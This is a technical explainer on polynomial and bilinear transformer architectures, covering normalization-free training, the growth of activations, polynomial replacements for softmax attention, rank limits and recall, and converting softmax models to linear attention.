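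This is a reason for caution, but it does not prove that removal would fail. The Lipschitz condition covers all possible inputs, and the lengths vary much less on ordinary text. An auxiliary loss can reduce the variation further, and the model can adapt while it trains. Softmax attention doesn't have a global Lipschitz constant either. When two scores are large and tied, a tiny change in one key can shift nearly all the attention from one position to another, and the output can jump by as much as the two values differ. Removing layer normalization still worked in models with softmax attention.

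The rate of growth is probably the more relevant difference. Even without normalization, the output of an attention head or a GELU layer grows at most in proportion to the norm of its input, apart from constants. Every layer of the converted GPT-2 therefore grows at most linearly, yet the XL model still produced losses in the millions on three unusual samples. In a bilinear transformer, the output of every MLP would grow quadratically, so similar failures could be more frequent or more extreme.

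RMSNorm should not be an additional obstacle, since it differs from LayerNorm only in steps that the weights can absorb. Model size could be an obstacle. Baroni, Khara and colleagues limit their claim to small models in the title of their slides for a later presentation of the GPT-2 work, *Small Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*. GPT-2 XL is small by current standards, and they had named more recent models as a next step. A direct test would be to apply the procedure to the bilinear version of TinyLlama, or to the smaller models that Pearce and colleagues trained with bilinear layers from the start.

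## Can a polynomial transformer be trained without normalization?

Researchers have trained small polynomial transformers with no normalization between the layers. The largest appears to be a two-layer language model with 2.9 million parameters, which has attention but no MLPs. Models with polynomial layers and hundreds of millions of parameters still use RMSNorm. Training without normalization from the start differs from removing it after training, because the weights change much more while nothing controls the scale of the vectors.

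### How quickly activations grow

Doubling the input of a bilinear layer without biases multiplies its output by 4. For bilinear attention the factor is 32, because every term multiplies five input vectors. If we ignore the residual connections, doubling the input of the first attention layer makes its output vectors 32 times as long, and the output of the MLP that follows grows by a factor of $32^2=1{,}024$. The table shows the calculation for two blocks.

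| After | Degree | Input 10% shorter | Input 10% longer | Input doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First attention layer | 5 | 0.59 | 1.6 | 32 |
| First MLP | 10 | 0.35 | 2.6 | 1,024 |
| Second attention layer | 50 | 0.005 | 117 | $1.1\times10^{15}$ |
| Second MLP | 100 | 0.00003 | 13,781 | $1.3\times10^{30}$ |

A third block would raise the degree to 1,000, and doubling the input would then multiply the output by about $10^{301}$. The largest number that the usual 32-bit format can hold is only about $3.4\times10^{38}$. By contrast, in a network of softmax attention and ReLU layers without biases, doubling the input only doubles the upper limit on the length of the output vector, at any depth.

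High powers make training difficult whether the input is slightly below 1 or slightly above it. The derivative of $x^{100}$ is about 0.003 at $x=0.9$, so gradient descent would hardly change the weights. At $x=1.1$ the derivative is about 1.25 million, and gradient descent would change them far too much.

The length of the text also matters, because bilinear attention adds up contributions from all earlier positions without dividing by anything. If these contributions are all similar, doubling the number of positions doubles the output of the first attention layer, and the first MLP squares this to a factor of 4. The second attention layer adds up twice as many terms, each $4^5$ times as large, for a factor of 2,048. The second MLP squares this to about 4.2 million.

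Dividing by a constant can fix this part of the problem. Roheda and colleagues point to an earlier kind of attention that uses ReLU instead of softmax and divides the scores by the number of tokens. In bilinear attention, the same division would keep the layer polynomial for any given text length, but it would not help with long vectors.

### Residual connections and small starting weights

Residual connections keep signals from vanishing but not from exploding. In a one-dimensional example, each layer adds a tenth of the square of its input, $x'=x+0.1x^2$. After five layers, an input of 1 becomes 1.8, while an input of 10 becomes 20, 60, 420, 18,060 and finally about 33 million. The residual term dominates when $x$ is well below 10, but the quadratic term overtakes it once $x$ exceeds 10.

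Starting training with small quadratic terms therefore helps. In their image generator, Roheda and colleagues multiply each quadratic term by a learned scale that starts at 0.1. A gate on each layer's output starts at zero, so at first every block returns its input unchanged. The learned scale is constant after training, so it can be multiplied into the weights.

Measures like these can keep a model stable on inputs that resemble its training data, but they can't guarantee stability on every input because a non-constant polynomial is unbounded.

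### One scalar from the first token

The two-layer language model comes from Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues. It has eight bilinear attention heads per layer and vectors with 256 entries. The only normalization is a division just before the unembedding, by the number

$$s=\sqrt{\frac1{256}\sum_{j=1}^{256}h_{0,j}^2+\epsilon},$$

where $h_0$ is the final residual stream vector of the first token. Every position in the text is divided by the same $s$.

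Suppose the vectors had two entries, with $(3,4)$ at the first position and $(6,8)$ at the second. Ignoring $\epsilon$, $s$ is about 3.54, so the vectors become about $(0.85,1.13)$ and $(1.70,2.26)$. The scalar preserves differences in length between positions, whereas RMSNorm would turn both vectors into about $(0.85,1.13)$.

Everything before the division is polynomial. Each attention layer has degree 5, so the final vectors have degree 25 in the token embeddings. The division does little to hinder weight-based analysis, because the first token can attend only to itself and $h_0$ therefore depends on no other token. With a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens, $s$ has at most 4,096 possible values, and one can compute them all in advance. Once the first token is known, the logits are exact polynomials in the embeddings of the other tokens.

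The scalar $s$ can't stop activations from growing inside the model, since it comes after both attention layers. If training makes all the vectors longer together, $s$ grows too, which can keep the logits in a reasonable range. But nothing limits a vector at a later position that is much longer than the first token's.

Doubling the input of a degree-25 polynomial can multiply its output by about 34 million, so it isn't obvious that even two layers should train well. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues also limited the size of the gradients, raised the learning rate gradually over the first 500 steps, and used weight decay, which pulls weights towards zero. Any of these could have helped keep training stable. Training covered about 3.9 billion tokens and took five hours on one A10 GPU.

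Most of the model's 2.9 million parameters are in the embedding and unembedding matrices, and only about 790,000 are in the attention layers. So the result is good evidence that a shallow polynomial transformer can do without internal normalization, but it is little evidence about deep ones, or about models with bilinear MLPs, where each block would have degree 10.

Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues also trained an image classifier with a single bilinear layer and no normalization. It recognized digits in photographs of house numbers with 83–85% accuracy. Explosive growth is not much of a risk in this model because its polynomial has degree 2 and pixel values have a fixed range.

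### Keeping RMSNorm in larger models

Roheda and colleagues' largest image generator has 1.6 billion parameters and still relies on RMSNorm. In an ordinary transformer, softmax limits the output of attention by limiting the attention weights. Here RMSNorm serves the same purpose by limiting the input to each polynomial layer.

In their network, a polynomial layer receives $u=\gamma\odot\mathrm{RMSNorm}(x)+\beta$, where the noise level and the image class determine $\gamma$ and $\beta$. A normalized vector with $d$ entries has length $\sqrt d$, which gives

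$$\|u\|\le b=\max_i|\gamma_i|\,\sqrt d+\|\beta\|,\qquad \|W^{(2)}(u,u)\|\le b^2\,\|W^{(2)}\|.$$

Here $W^{(2)}$ is the layer's quadratic part and $\|W^{(2)}\|$ measures the size of its coefficients. The quadratic part adds at most this fixed amount to the residual stream, however long $x$ is, so for fixed weights the length of the stream grows at most linearly with the number of layers. Without normalization, the exponent itself grows exponentially with depth.

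Limiting $u$ also limits the derivative, because the derivative is an affine function of $u$. For a symmetric quadratic part, it is $W^{(1)}+2W^{(2)}(u,\cdot)$, where $W^{(1)}$ is the linear part.

Roheda and colleagues compared their network with a transformer of similar size, but they did not test removing RMSNorm. Replacing attention with a polynomial layer improved the FID, an image quality measure where lower is better, from 3.66 to 3.54, and replacing the MLP as well improved it to 3.41. All three versions used RMSNorm, so the comparison shows that polynomial layers work well with normalization, but it does not show whether they need it.

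The same holds for language models of about 500 million parameters with bilinear attention and bilinear MLPs. These models keep RMSNorm and also normalize the queries and keys, which leaves several square roots in every attention term.

### Dividing inside attention

A third way to control scale is to normalize the attention weights without using exponentials. Tongloy, Pongsopa and Jomtarak (2026), in *Reading Why*, built a small text classifier with no LayerNorm and with the attention weights

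$$A_{ij}=\frac{|s_{ij}|^2}{\sum_k |s_{ik}|^2}.$$

The score $s_{ij}$ is the inner product of a complex-valued query and key. The formula resembles the Born rule of quantum physics, in which a probability is the squared magnitude of a complex number. Each MLP multiplies two linear maps of its input, and the output probabilities are also ratios of squared magnitudes.

This model is a ratio of polynomials at any depth, since it contains no square roots or exponentials. It is not a polynomial, because its attention weights are nonnegative and sum to 1. It is still easier to analyse than a model with bilinear attention and RMSNorm, where square roots accumulate.

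The denominators also greatly slow growth. If every vector doubles in length, the attention weights stay the same and the head's output only doubles. The MLP's output then grows by a factor of 4. After a second block the factor is 16, compared with $1.3\times10^{30}$ for two fully polynomial blocks. These figures again ignore residual connections.

Tongloy and colleagues also measured how fast the output grows in the trained model with its denominators held constant, which turns the model into a polynomial of degree at most 200. They scaled all the word vectors by a factor $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. The part of the output they wanted to explain grew roughly as $\alpha^k$, with $k$ between about 30 and 45. At that rate, making the word vectors 10% shorter would shrink that part of the output to between 1% and 4% of its original value. Growth in a trained network with residual connections is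 therefore slower than its degree would allow, but still very fast.

With the denominators recalculated as usual, the model is much less sensitive to scale, but multiplying all the word amplitudes by 1.5 still changed the answer for 9.5% of 200 test examples, and for 5.5% and 7.5% in two other training runs. This happens because the MLP's output is quadratic, so it grows faster than the residual stream it is added to. To limit the effect, the model divides the input vectors of an $n$-word text by $\sqrt n$.

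### What happened without LayerNorm

The task was to classify whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. Tongloy and colleagues trained several models, each with two blocks and about 1.5 million parameters. One used real numbers, squared attention scores divided by their sum, and bilinear MLPs. The researchers then replaced its attention, its MLPs, or both. The table gives average accuracies over three training runs.

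| Attention | MLP | LayerNorm | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared scores divided by their sum | Bilinear | No | 78.98% |
| Squared scores divided by their sum | GELU | No | 77.13% |
| Softmax | Bilinear | No | 65.65% |
| Softmax | GELU | No | 65.47% |
| Softmax | GELU | Yes | 76.62% |

The last two rows are the closest thing to a test of LayerNorm, and the softmax model does about 11 points worse without it. The models with squared scores do well without LayerNorm, even with bilinear MLPs. If the growth of bilinear layers were the main obstacle at this depth, we would expect the opposite.

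One possible reason is that softmax is sensitive to scale. Suppose a query has scores of 2 and 1 with two keys. Squaring the scores and dividing each by the total gives weights of 0.8 and 0.2, while softmax gives 0.73 and 0.27. If the query and keys all double in length, the scores quadruple to 8 and 4. Squaring still gives 0.8 and 0.2, but softmax now gives 0.98 and 0.02, so longer vectors can put almost all the attention on one word.

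Tongloy and colleagues warn against judging softmax by this result, because they did not tune the learning rate for the versions without LayerNorm. The task is also easy. A model that ignores word order and averages word vectors scored 77.79%, so high accuracy doesn't prove that the attention layers learned much.

The only sign of instability was that a variant of the complex-valued model with fourth powers instead of squares diverged at a learning rate of 0.005. The softmax model with LayerNorm also did badly at that rate, but it reached 63% accuracy on held-out data.

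The same work includes a one-layer classifier whose attention weights have no denominator, so its only division is in the final probabilities. It reached 74.67%, compared with 77.45% for the two-block complex-valued model. The two designs differ in several other ways, so the missing denominator may not be the reason for the lower score.

### Replacing normalization with tanh

Ordinary transformers can train without normalization if another function limits the size of their activations. Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers without Normalization*, noticed that LayerNorm in trained transformers often maps its inputs to outputs along an S-shaped curve. They replaced it with Dynamic Tanh,

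$$\mathrm{DyT}(x)_i=\gamma_i\tanh(\alpha x_i)+\beta_i,$$

where $\alpha$ is one learned number per layer. Their models performed about as well as normalized ones, including language models with up to 70 billion parameters. A successor called Derf uses the error function instead, in the form $\mathrm{erf}(\alpha x+s)$ with a learned shift $s$.

Dynamic Tanh would limit the input to a bilinear layer much as RMSNorm does, but it transforms each entry independently of the others. With $\alpha=0.5$ and gains of 1, it maps the first entry of both $(3,4)$ and $(3,12)$ to 0.91. RMSNorm maps it to 0.85 for $(3,4)$ and 0.34 for $(3,12)$.

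For weight-based analysis, though, tanh is worse than RMSNorm. Tanh is bounded and not constant, so it isn't a polynomial, and neither is any other nonconstant elementwise function that keeps activations within fixed limits. RMSNorm multiplies the whole vector by one unknown number without changing its direction, so the eigenvectors of a following bilinear layer still describe that layer's output. Tanh multiplies each entry by a different number, $\tanh(\alpha x_i)/x_i$. In a model the size of GPT-2 Small, freezing tanh on one input would require recording 768 numbers per position, while freezing RMSNorm would require only one.

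Tanh also changes the direction of the vector. RMSNorm gives the same output for $(3,4)$ and $(6,8)$, which point in the same direction, but with $\alpha=0.5$ Dynamic Tanh gives about $(0.91,0.96)$ and $(1.00,1.00)$. As with ReLU and GELU, one can't analyse the input one direction at a time.

Replacing tanh with a polynomial would defeat its purpose, which is to limit large activations. The first two terms of tanh's power series, $z-z^3/3$, are a good approximation for small inputs and give 0.458 at $z=0.5$, where tanh is 0.462. At $z=3$ they give $-6$, where tanh is 0.995, so the polynomial would amplify large activations instead of limiting them.

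## Which polynomial can replace softmax, and what does it cost?

The main polynomial replacement for softmax attention is bilinear attention, which multiplies two sets of query-key scores. In apparently the only direct comparison at substantial scale, language models with bilinear attention needed about 4% more batches of training data than softmax models to reach the same loss. The average loss could understate the disadvantage, because related kinds of attention do almost as well as softmax on most tokens but clearly worse when a model has to recall a detail from much earlier in the text.

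### Three polynomial patterns

The simplest option is to delete softmax and use the raw scores as attention weights, which gives a layer of degree 3. Squaring every score first raises the degree to 5. Bilinear attention also has degree 5, but it multiplies two different scores, each with its own query and key matrices:

$$A_{ij}=s_{ij}\,s'_{ij},\qquad s_{ij}=(W_Qx_i)\cdot(W_Kx_j),\qquad s'_{ij}=(W'_Qx_i)\cdot(W'_Kx_j)$$

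Squared attention is the special case in which the two sets of matrices are the same.

Suppose a head has the query $(2,1)$ and can attend to three positions with keys $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(-1,1)$. The scores are 2, 1 and −1. Bilinear attention also uses a second query, here $(1,1)$, and a second set of keys, here $(1,1)$, $(1,-1)$ and $(0,1)$, which give scores of 2, 0 and 1. The values at the three positions are 1, 2 and 3.

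| Pattern | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 0.705 | 0.259 | 0.035 | 1.33 |
| Raw scores | 2 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Squared scores | 4 | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| Bilinear | 4 | 0 | −1 | 1 |

The softmax output always lies between the smallest and the largest value, while the squared scores give 9, three times the largest value. Raw and bilinear patterns can have negative weights, so a head can subtract the value at a position. Squaring removes the sign of the score, so position 3, whose key points away from the query, gets the same weight as position 2, whose key matches the query moderately well.

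Raw scores have a different weakness. For a given text, the head's output is a linear function of the query $q$:

$$\sum_j (q\cdot k_j)\,v_j=\Big(\sum_j v_jk_j^\top\Big)q$$

If the query is the sum of two parts, the head retrieves what each part would have retrieved alone and adds the results. It can't select only the positions that match both parts. Multiplying two scores makes this possible. If one score is large for names and the other for female characters, their product is large for a woman's name. Softmax can do something similar because the exponential turns a sum of scores into a product, $e^{s+s'}=e^s\,e^{s'}$. But the product of two negative scores is positive, so a bilinear head can also give a large weight to a position that matches neither part.

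A product of two scores can be written as a difference of two squares, like the product of sentiment and negation in Pearce and colleagues' MLP example. One bilinear head is therefore equivalent to a squared head for $s+s'$ minus a squared head for $s-s'$. The squared heads would generally need queries and keys twice as long, because each combines both sets of scores.

The second set of queries and keys gives a bilinear attention layer six large matrices instead of four, or about 50% more parameters. The two-layer language model of Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues also has a fixed attention scale of 0.35 and biases on all its queries and keys, which add terms of lower degree. The biases and scale are constant after training, so the layer remains a polynomial of degree 5.

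The lower degree of raw scores is an advantage when layers stack. Twelve blocks with raw-score attention and bilinear MLPs have degree $6^{12}$, or about 2 billion, compared with $10^{12}$ for bilinear attention. Both polynomials are far too large to write out in full.

### Linear attention is often a ratio

The literature calls several different things "linear attention", and only some of them are polynomial. *Learning to (Learn at Test Time)* (2023) separates two of them. One replaces softmax with a plain mean, so the weights are raw scores divided by the number of tokens. For a fixed text length, this is a polynomial of degree 3. The other is the version that made linear attention popular in 2020. It passes queries and keys through a function $\varphi$, called a feature map, and divides by the sum of the results:

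$$A_{ij}=\frac{\varphi(q_i)\cdot\varphi(k_j)}{\sum_{m\le i}\varphi(q_i)\cdot\varphi(k_m)}$$

If the entries of $\varphi$ are never negative, the weights are nonnegative and sum to 1, so Roheda and colleagues' theorem on averaging rules out any non-affine polynomial. When $\varphi$ is itself a polynomial, the weights are ratios of polynomials.

Squared attention can also be used with or without a denominator. In *Scaling Context Requires Rethinking Attention*, Gelada, Buckman and colleagues (2025) define power attention, whose weights are the scores raised to a power $p$. The definition has no denominator, but in their experiments they divide by the sum of the weights. *Conformal Transformations for Symmetric Power Transformers* (2025) explains that $p$ then has to be even, because only even powers guarantee nonnegative weights. With $p=1$, scores of 1 and −1 would sum to zero and the division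 would fail. In the example above, dividing the squared scores by their sum of 6 gives weights of 0.67, 0.17 and 0.17 and an output of 1.5, back within the range of the values.

Most published evidence on squared scores concerns this normalized version. We can learn something from it about how well squared scores select information, but little about whether a model can train without the denominator.

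### Imitating the exponential

A polynomial could also try to copy softmax. The exponential has the power series $1+s+\tfrac12s^2+\dots$, and stopping after the squared term gives another pattern of degree 5. Two bilinear heads with biases can produce it, at least without rotary position embeddings, because

$$1+s+\tfrac12s^2=\tfrac12(1+s)^2+\tfrac12.$$

The first term is a squared score with a constant added, and the second gives every position the same weight.

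*Expanding Attention* (Huang, 2026) measured how closely such truncated series match softmax on random queries and keys when the denominator is kept. With the series up to $s^2$, the relative error was 0.065%. The next term reduced it about 18-fold but made the computation 14 times slower. Stopping after $s$ is a worse choice because $1+s$ can be negative. In one test, it made 13.7% of the weights negative before division, and adding the squared term left none negative.

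This accuracy depends on scores close to zero. Huang scaled every query and key to length 1 and divided their product by 2, so all scores lay between −0.5 and 0.5. In that range, softmax can hardly concentrate attention on any position. No position can get more than $e\approx2.7$ times the weight of another, and in a text of 2,048 tokens, the length Huang used, a single position can receive at most 0.13% of the attention. Outside that range, the truncated series is inaccurate. At a score of 4 it gives 13 instead of 54.6, and at −4 it gives 5 instead of 0.018, so the polynomial gives substantial weight to a position that softmax would give almost none. Scaling the queries and keys to a fixed length is also a normalization, which adds square roots to the formula.

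A short power series is therefore a good approximation mostly where softmax is nearly uniform. A model trained from scratch doesn't need to copy the exponential, and squared and bilinear scores are simpler.

### Turning two score matrices into one

Bilinear attention is a form of linear attention on longer vectors. To see why, write out the product of two scores for queries $q,q'$ and keys $k,k'$ with $d_h$ entries each, where $d_h$ is the head size:

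$$(q\cdot k)(q'\cdot k')=\sum_{a,b}q_ak_a\,q'_bk'_b=\sum_{a,b}(q_aq'_b)(k_ak'_b)$$

The right-hand side is the inner product of two vectors with $d_h^2$ entries. The first, written $q\otimes q'$, contains all the products $q_aq'_b$, and the second contains all the products $k_ak'_b$. Stacking these vectors for all positions gives matrices $\tilde Q$ and $\tilde K$, and the elementwise product of the two score matrices is $\tilde Q\tilde K^\top$. This also holds with rotary embeddings, since they only rotate the queries and keys before the products are taken.

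In the example, the long query $q\otimes q'$ is $(2,2,1,1)$, and the three long keys are $(1,1,0,0)$, $(0,0,1,-1)$ and $(0,-1,0,1)$. Their inner products with the long query are 4, 0 and −1, as in the table.

The identity limits the rank of the attention pattern, the number of linearly independent rows. A product of two matrices can't have a higher rank than the number of columns in the first, so the rank of a bilinear pattern is at most $d_h^2$. Squared attention has a lower limit because $q_aq_b$ and $q_bq_a$ are the same number, which leaves only $d_h(d_h+1)/2$ different products. Huang checked this for keys with six entries, which give 36 products but only 21 different ones. The long vectors of 2,000 random keys spanned 21 dimensions, and compressing them to 21 dimensions caused no error, while compressing them to 20 caused an error of 0.35%.

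| Pattern | Limit on rank | $d_h=64$ | $d_h=128$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw scores | $d_h$ | 64 | 128 |
| Squared scores | $d_h(d_h+1)/2$ | 2,080 | 8,256 |
| Bilinear | $d_h^2$ | 4,096 | 16,384 |
| Softmax | Number of positions | No fixed limit | No fixed limit |

These limits apply before the causal mask, which sets the weights on later positions to zero and can raise the rank. For example, a pattern of all ones has rank 1, but masking it gives a triangular matrix of full rank. The limits still apply to attention from a later part of a text to an earlier part, because the mask removes nothing there.

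Rux, Hertrich and Neumayer (2026), in *Quasi Linear Kernel Attention with Infinite Capacity*, show what the rank limit means in practice by asking how long a text can be if each query must attend only to its matching key, so that the pattern is the identity matrix. Softmax can get arbitrarily close to this pattern at any length, even with two-entry queries and keys, if the entries are large enough. A pattern built from $L$ products can't do this for more than $L$ positions, because its squared errors over $N$ positions sum to at least $N-L$. A bilinear head with two-entry queries and keys could therefore separate at most four positions.

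Dividing each row by its sum doesn't help, because rescaling rows doesn't change the rank. A high rank doesn't guarantee success either. Rux and colleagues describe an attention rule with unlimited rank that can separate only two positions.

Small models may never reach the rank limit. The language model of Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues has heads of size 32, which allows a rank of 1,024, but it reads texts of only 512 tokens.

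### Two ways to order the computation

The same identity offers a choice between two ways to compute the head's output. If $V$ is the matrix of value vectors, then, ignoring the mask,

$$(\tilde Q\tilde K^\top)\,V=\tilde Q\,(\tilde K^\top V).$$

The left-hand side computes a weight for each pair of positions, which takes on the order of $N^2d_h$ multiplications for $N$ tokens. The right-hand side first combines all the keys and values into a matrix with $d_h^2$ rows and $d_h$ columns and then applies it to each query, which takes on the order of $N d_h^3$. The two costs are equal at

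$$N=d_h^2.$$

For a head size of 128, computing in the second order needs fewer multiplications once the text is longer than 16,384 tokens, and about 61 times fewer at a million tokens. Softmax doesn't allow this choice because it has to apply the exponential to each score separately.

A language model can't use future tokens, so it builds the combined matrix one position at a time, adding the product of that position's long key and its value. This running sum, called the state, has a fixed size of about 2.1 million numbers per head when $d_h=128$. A softmax model instead stores every earlier key and value in a cache that reaches the same size after 8,192 tokens and keeps growing.

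Real programs gain less than the operation count suggests. Gelada and colleagues compared squared attention with FlashAttention, a highly optimized program for softmax, on texts of 65,536 tokens. Squared attention processed 8.6 times as many tokens per second with heads of size 32 and 3.3 times as many with heads of size 64. A count based on $d_h^2$ would give factors of 64 and 16. They note that their program uses the hardware less efficiently than FlashAttention. Storing only the 2,080 different products for a head of size 64 would save memory, but graphics processors handle their irregular arrangement poorly. Gelada and colleagues therefore compute the products in square blocks, which raises the number to 2,304 for blocks with eight entries per side.

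In Huang's test on an ordinary processor with a head size of 16, the crossover came at about 728 tokens, although $d_h^2$ is only 256. Both results suggest that the crossover for heads of size 128 would come later than the estimated 16,384 tokens.

The order of multiplication doesn't change the function the head computes, apart from rounding error. So a researcher can compute the pattern explicitly when analysing a short text, and run the same model with the faster method on a long one.

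### Selecting one token among many

Softmax can focus on a single position more easily than a low-degree polynomial can, because exponentials turn a difference between scores into a ratio between weights. Suppose one relevant token has a score of 10 and 1,000 others each have a score of 1. The table shows the relevant token's share of the total weight.

| Pattern | Share of the relevant token | Degree of the layer | Rank limit at $d_h=64$ |
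|---|---|---|---|
| Raw scores | 1% | 3 | 64 |
| Squared scores | 9% | 5 | 2,080 |
| Fourth powers | 91% | 9 | 766,480 |
| Softmax | 89% | Not polynomial | No fixed limit |

Squared scores could match softmax here if the relevant token had a score of 90 instead of 10. Fourth powers do slightly better than softmax with the original scores, but they raise the degree to 9, and the state grows in proportion to the number of products. Bilinear attention can also become selective by multiplying two scores, because a second score close to zero removes an irrelevant token even when its first score is fairly large. The model has to learn queries and keys that do this, and the rank limit restricts how many positions it can separate this way.

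*Statistical Advantage of Softmax Attention* (2025) studies this kind of task in theory, using a regression problem whose answer depends on a single position. It argues that on this problem softmax has statistical and computational advantages over attention based on feature maps, in addition to being able to represent more functions.

Softmax is also more sensitive to small changes in a score. *Kernelized Linear Attention* (2026) compares it with a different feature-map attention on one pair of coordinates that rotates with position. For the same change in relative position, the softmax weight fell by 4.1% and the feature-map weight by 1.0%.

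A polynomial head's attention weights don't have to sum to 1, which can be useful. If nothing in the text is relevant, the head can give every position a weight near zero and add almost nothing to the residual stream. A softmax head's weights always sum to 1, so to add almost nothing it needs to attend to a position whose value vector is small.

In trained models, bilinear attention reportedly produces denser patterns than softmax, with more positions receiving noticeable weight. This fits the arithmetic above, since a product of scores is negligible only if at least one is close to zero. Denser patterns are a drawback for interpretability because an explanation of the head's output has to include more positions. They might suit some tasks better, and chess and Othello have been suggested as examples, but there seem to be no published measurements comparing the two kinds of attention on either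 game.

### Language models with 500 million parameters

The 4% figure comes from a January 2026 comparison of four language models with about 500 million parameters each, one for each combination of MLP (SwiGLU or bilinear) and attention (softmax or bilinear). All four trained on web text from FineWeb, and the comparison measured how many batches each needed to reach a cross-entropy loss of 3.0.

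Replacing SwiGLU with a bilinear MLP made almost no difference, consistent with earlier results from Shazeer and from Pearce and colleagues. Replacing softmax with bilinear attention caused nearly all of the 4% increase. If this held in general, it would be a small sacrifice for a model whose attention is a polynomial of its queries, keys and values.

Several features of the experiment make the figure uncertain:

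- At about the size of GPT-2 Small, the polynomial versions did much worse than the standard ones. This could mean that they catch up as models grow. The researcher who ran the comparison thinks a more likely reason is that the training program had been tuned very closely for softmax models of that size.
- The models with bilinear attention had about 10% more parameters, because of the second set of queries and keys. A fair comparison would give the softmax models the same number.
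- Softmax ran much faster in practice, thanks to an optimized program that bilinear attention lacked. The comparison counts batches and assumes that both kinds of attention take equally long per batch.

One attempt to check the effect of the extra parameters failed. Differential attention also uses two sets of queries and keys, and its inventors report that it needs about a third fewer parameters or training tokens than ordinary attention. In this experiment it did about 100% worse, possibly because of a programming error, unsuitable settings or the experiment's scale. Whatever the cause, the result shows how badly an unfamiliar kind of attention can perform in a program tuned for another kind, and this may have affected bilinear attention too.

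The researcher estimates that bilinear attention is between 15% worse and 10% better than softmax. That range seems more informative than the 4% figure. Searching for better settings could improve the polynomial models, but comparing models with equal parameter counts could make them look worse.

The four models also kept RMSNorm and normalized their queries and keys, so the scores stayed within fixed limits. The comparison therefore tests the bilinear pattern under favourable conditions. A fully polynomial model would have to do without those limits, which could hurt performance more than replacing softmax does.

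No one seems to have independently replicated the result or measured how the gap changes with model size. The closest evidence comes from other designs, such as the 340-million-parameter models in *Kernelized Linear Attention*, which do about as well as softmax models on multiple-choice tests but predict text less accurately.

### Squared scores on long texts

Gelada and colleagues tested squared attention on very long documents (65,536 tokens). In RWKV, a language model, they compared the original linear attention with softmax and with normalized squared scores. For the same amount of computation, squared attention reached the lowest loss.

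They attribute its success to the size of the state. In another experiment, they trained several types of model with linear and with softmax attention. The two performed equally well on texts of 32 tokens, but softmax was better at 8,192 tokens, where it could draw on 256 times as much stored information as linear attention. Squaring the scores makes the state of linear attention about 32 times larger when the head size is 64, without adding parameters. On the long documents, the original RWKV made almost no use of text beyond the most recent 2,000 tokens, while the squared version used long contexts nearly as well as softmax did.

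This is encouraging for polynomial attention, but its advantage over softmax comes from speed. Softmax needs so much computation at 65,536 tokens that the softmax model could take far fewer training steps with the same total computation. Gelada and colleagues expect softmax to overtake squared attention with enough training, because softmax has a larger state. They also say that training on such long texts is not the best use of computation on their data. Their models divided the attention weights by their sum and used a learned gate to reduce the influence of old tokens, so the result doesn't show that the polynomial alone would train equally well.

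### Recalling details from earlier in a text

Average loss can hide weak recall, because few tokens depend on recall. Lindqvist and Orvieto (2026) demonstrated this in *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention*, using models of about 340 million parameters to compare softmax with four modern kinds of linear attention. The linear kinds all compress the earlier text into a fixed-size state. They looked separately at tokens that complete a rare pair of tokens already seen in the same text. A model that remembers the earlier pair can predict its second token easily.

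Only 1.7% of tokens were of this kind. On these, the linear models' loss was 0.12 to 0.22 higher than the softmax model's. On all other tokens, the differences ranged from −0.02 to 0.04. The gap on the rare pairs therefore adds less than 0.004 to the average loss and would barely show up in a test that only measures when a model reaches a loss of 3.0.

Distance and exact repetition made the gap larger. When a rare token appeared for the second time, at least 512 tokens after the first, and followed the same token as before, the linear models' loss was 0.52 to 0.85 higher. If it followed a different token, the difference was at most 0.20.

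A question-answering test showed the same pattern, with softmax clearly ahead only when the prompt contained an exact cue. Lindqvist and Orvieto took a document that contained the answer to a trivia question and replaced that answer with a different one, to see whether the model would follow the document. When they asked the question in its usual form, softmax gave the new answer in 16.4% of cases and the best linear model in 14.4%. When the prompt instead ended with the four words that came before the answer in the document, softmax gave the new answer in 73.8% of cases and the linear model in 60.3%.

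These models have a limited state, as bilinear attention does, but none of them uses bilinear attention, and their forgetting and correction rules make them more complicated than the patterns above. To measure the effect of state size, Lindqvist and Orvieto gave small single-purpose models a list of random key-value pairs and asked for each key's value. Softmax solved every version of this task. Linear attention with a state of 1,024 numbers recalled about 32 pairs, and quadrupling the state quadrupled the number of pairs. Adding parameters without enlarging the state made little difference. With a larger vocabulary, the limit was about one pair for every 36 numbers in the state.

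By this rule, a raw-score head of size 128, whose state has 16,384 numbers, could recall about 455 pairs. A bilinear head of the same size has a state 128 times as large, so by the same rule it could recall about 58,000. That estimate is probably too high, because the entries of the long keys are products of only 256 numbers and can't vary independently. Still, it suggests that bilinear attention should have much less trouble with recall than ordinary linear attention. Nobody appears to have published a recall test of bilinear attention that would confirm or refute this.

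Even for linear attention, state size is only part of the explanation. A single layer with the state size used in the 340-million-parameter models learned to recall 3,442 out of 4,096 pairs from a text of about 16,000 tokens when trained only on that task. Ordinary language-model training left much of this capacity unused. In the last 20% of training, Lindqvist and Orvieto repeated some sentences within a text and gave more weight to tokens that are easier to predict with a long context. Together, these changes lowered the linear models' loss on distant rare pairs to that of a softmax model with standard training, but made general text prediction slightly worse.

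## Can a trained softmax transformer be converted into a polynomial one?

Researchers have converted trained softmax transformers as large as Llama 3 8B into polynomials so that the models can run on encrypted data, but the polynomials' degrees are far too high for anyone to read the models from their weights. A larger body of work replaces softmax with linear attention for speed, in models with up to 405 billion parameters, but the new attention layers still contain exponentials or gates. No one seems to have fine-tuned a softmax model to use bilinear attention in order to interpret it.

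### Training linear attention to imitate softmax

Training a large linear-attention model from scratch is expensive, so many researchers start from a trained softmax model and replace its attention layers. *On-Policy Attention Linearization* (2026) lists the usual steps: first training each new layer to match the layer it replaces, then training the whole model to match the original's predictions, and finally continuing ordinary training on more text. Most methods use only some of these steps.

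*LoLCATs* (Zhang, Arora and colleagues, 2024) used a two-step version that needs little training. The first step freezes the model and gives each head two small trainable feature maps, $\varphi_q$ for queries and $\varphi_k$ for keys. The attention weights are inner products of these features divided by their sum, as in the popular kind of linear attention described earlier. Training reduces the squared difference between the head's new output and its softmax output. Each layer still receives its input from the original softmax layers, so errors in one layer don't disturb the training of the next. In the second step, the new attention replaces softmax attention in every layer, and the model trains on next-token prediction. This training changes only the attention matrices, by adding a low-rank matrix to each. The whole procedure used 40 million tokens.

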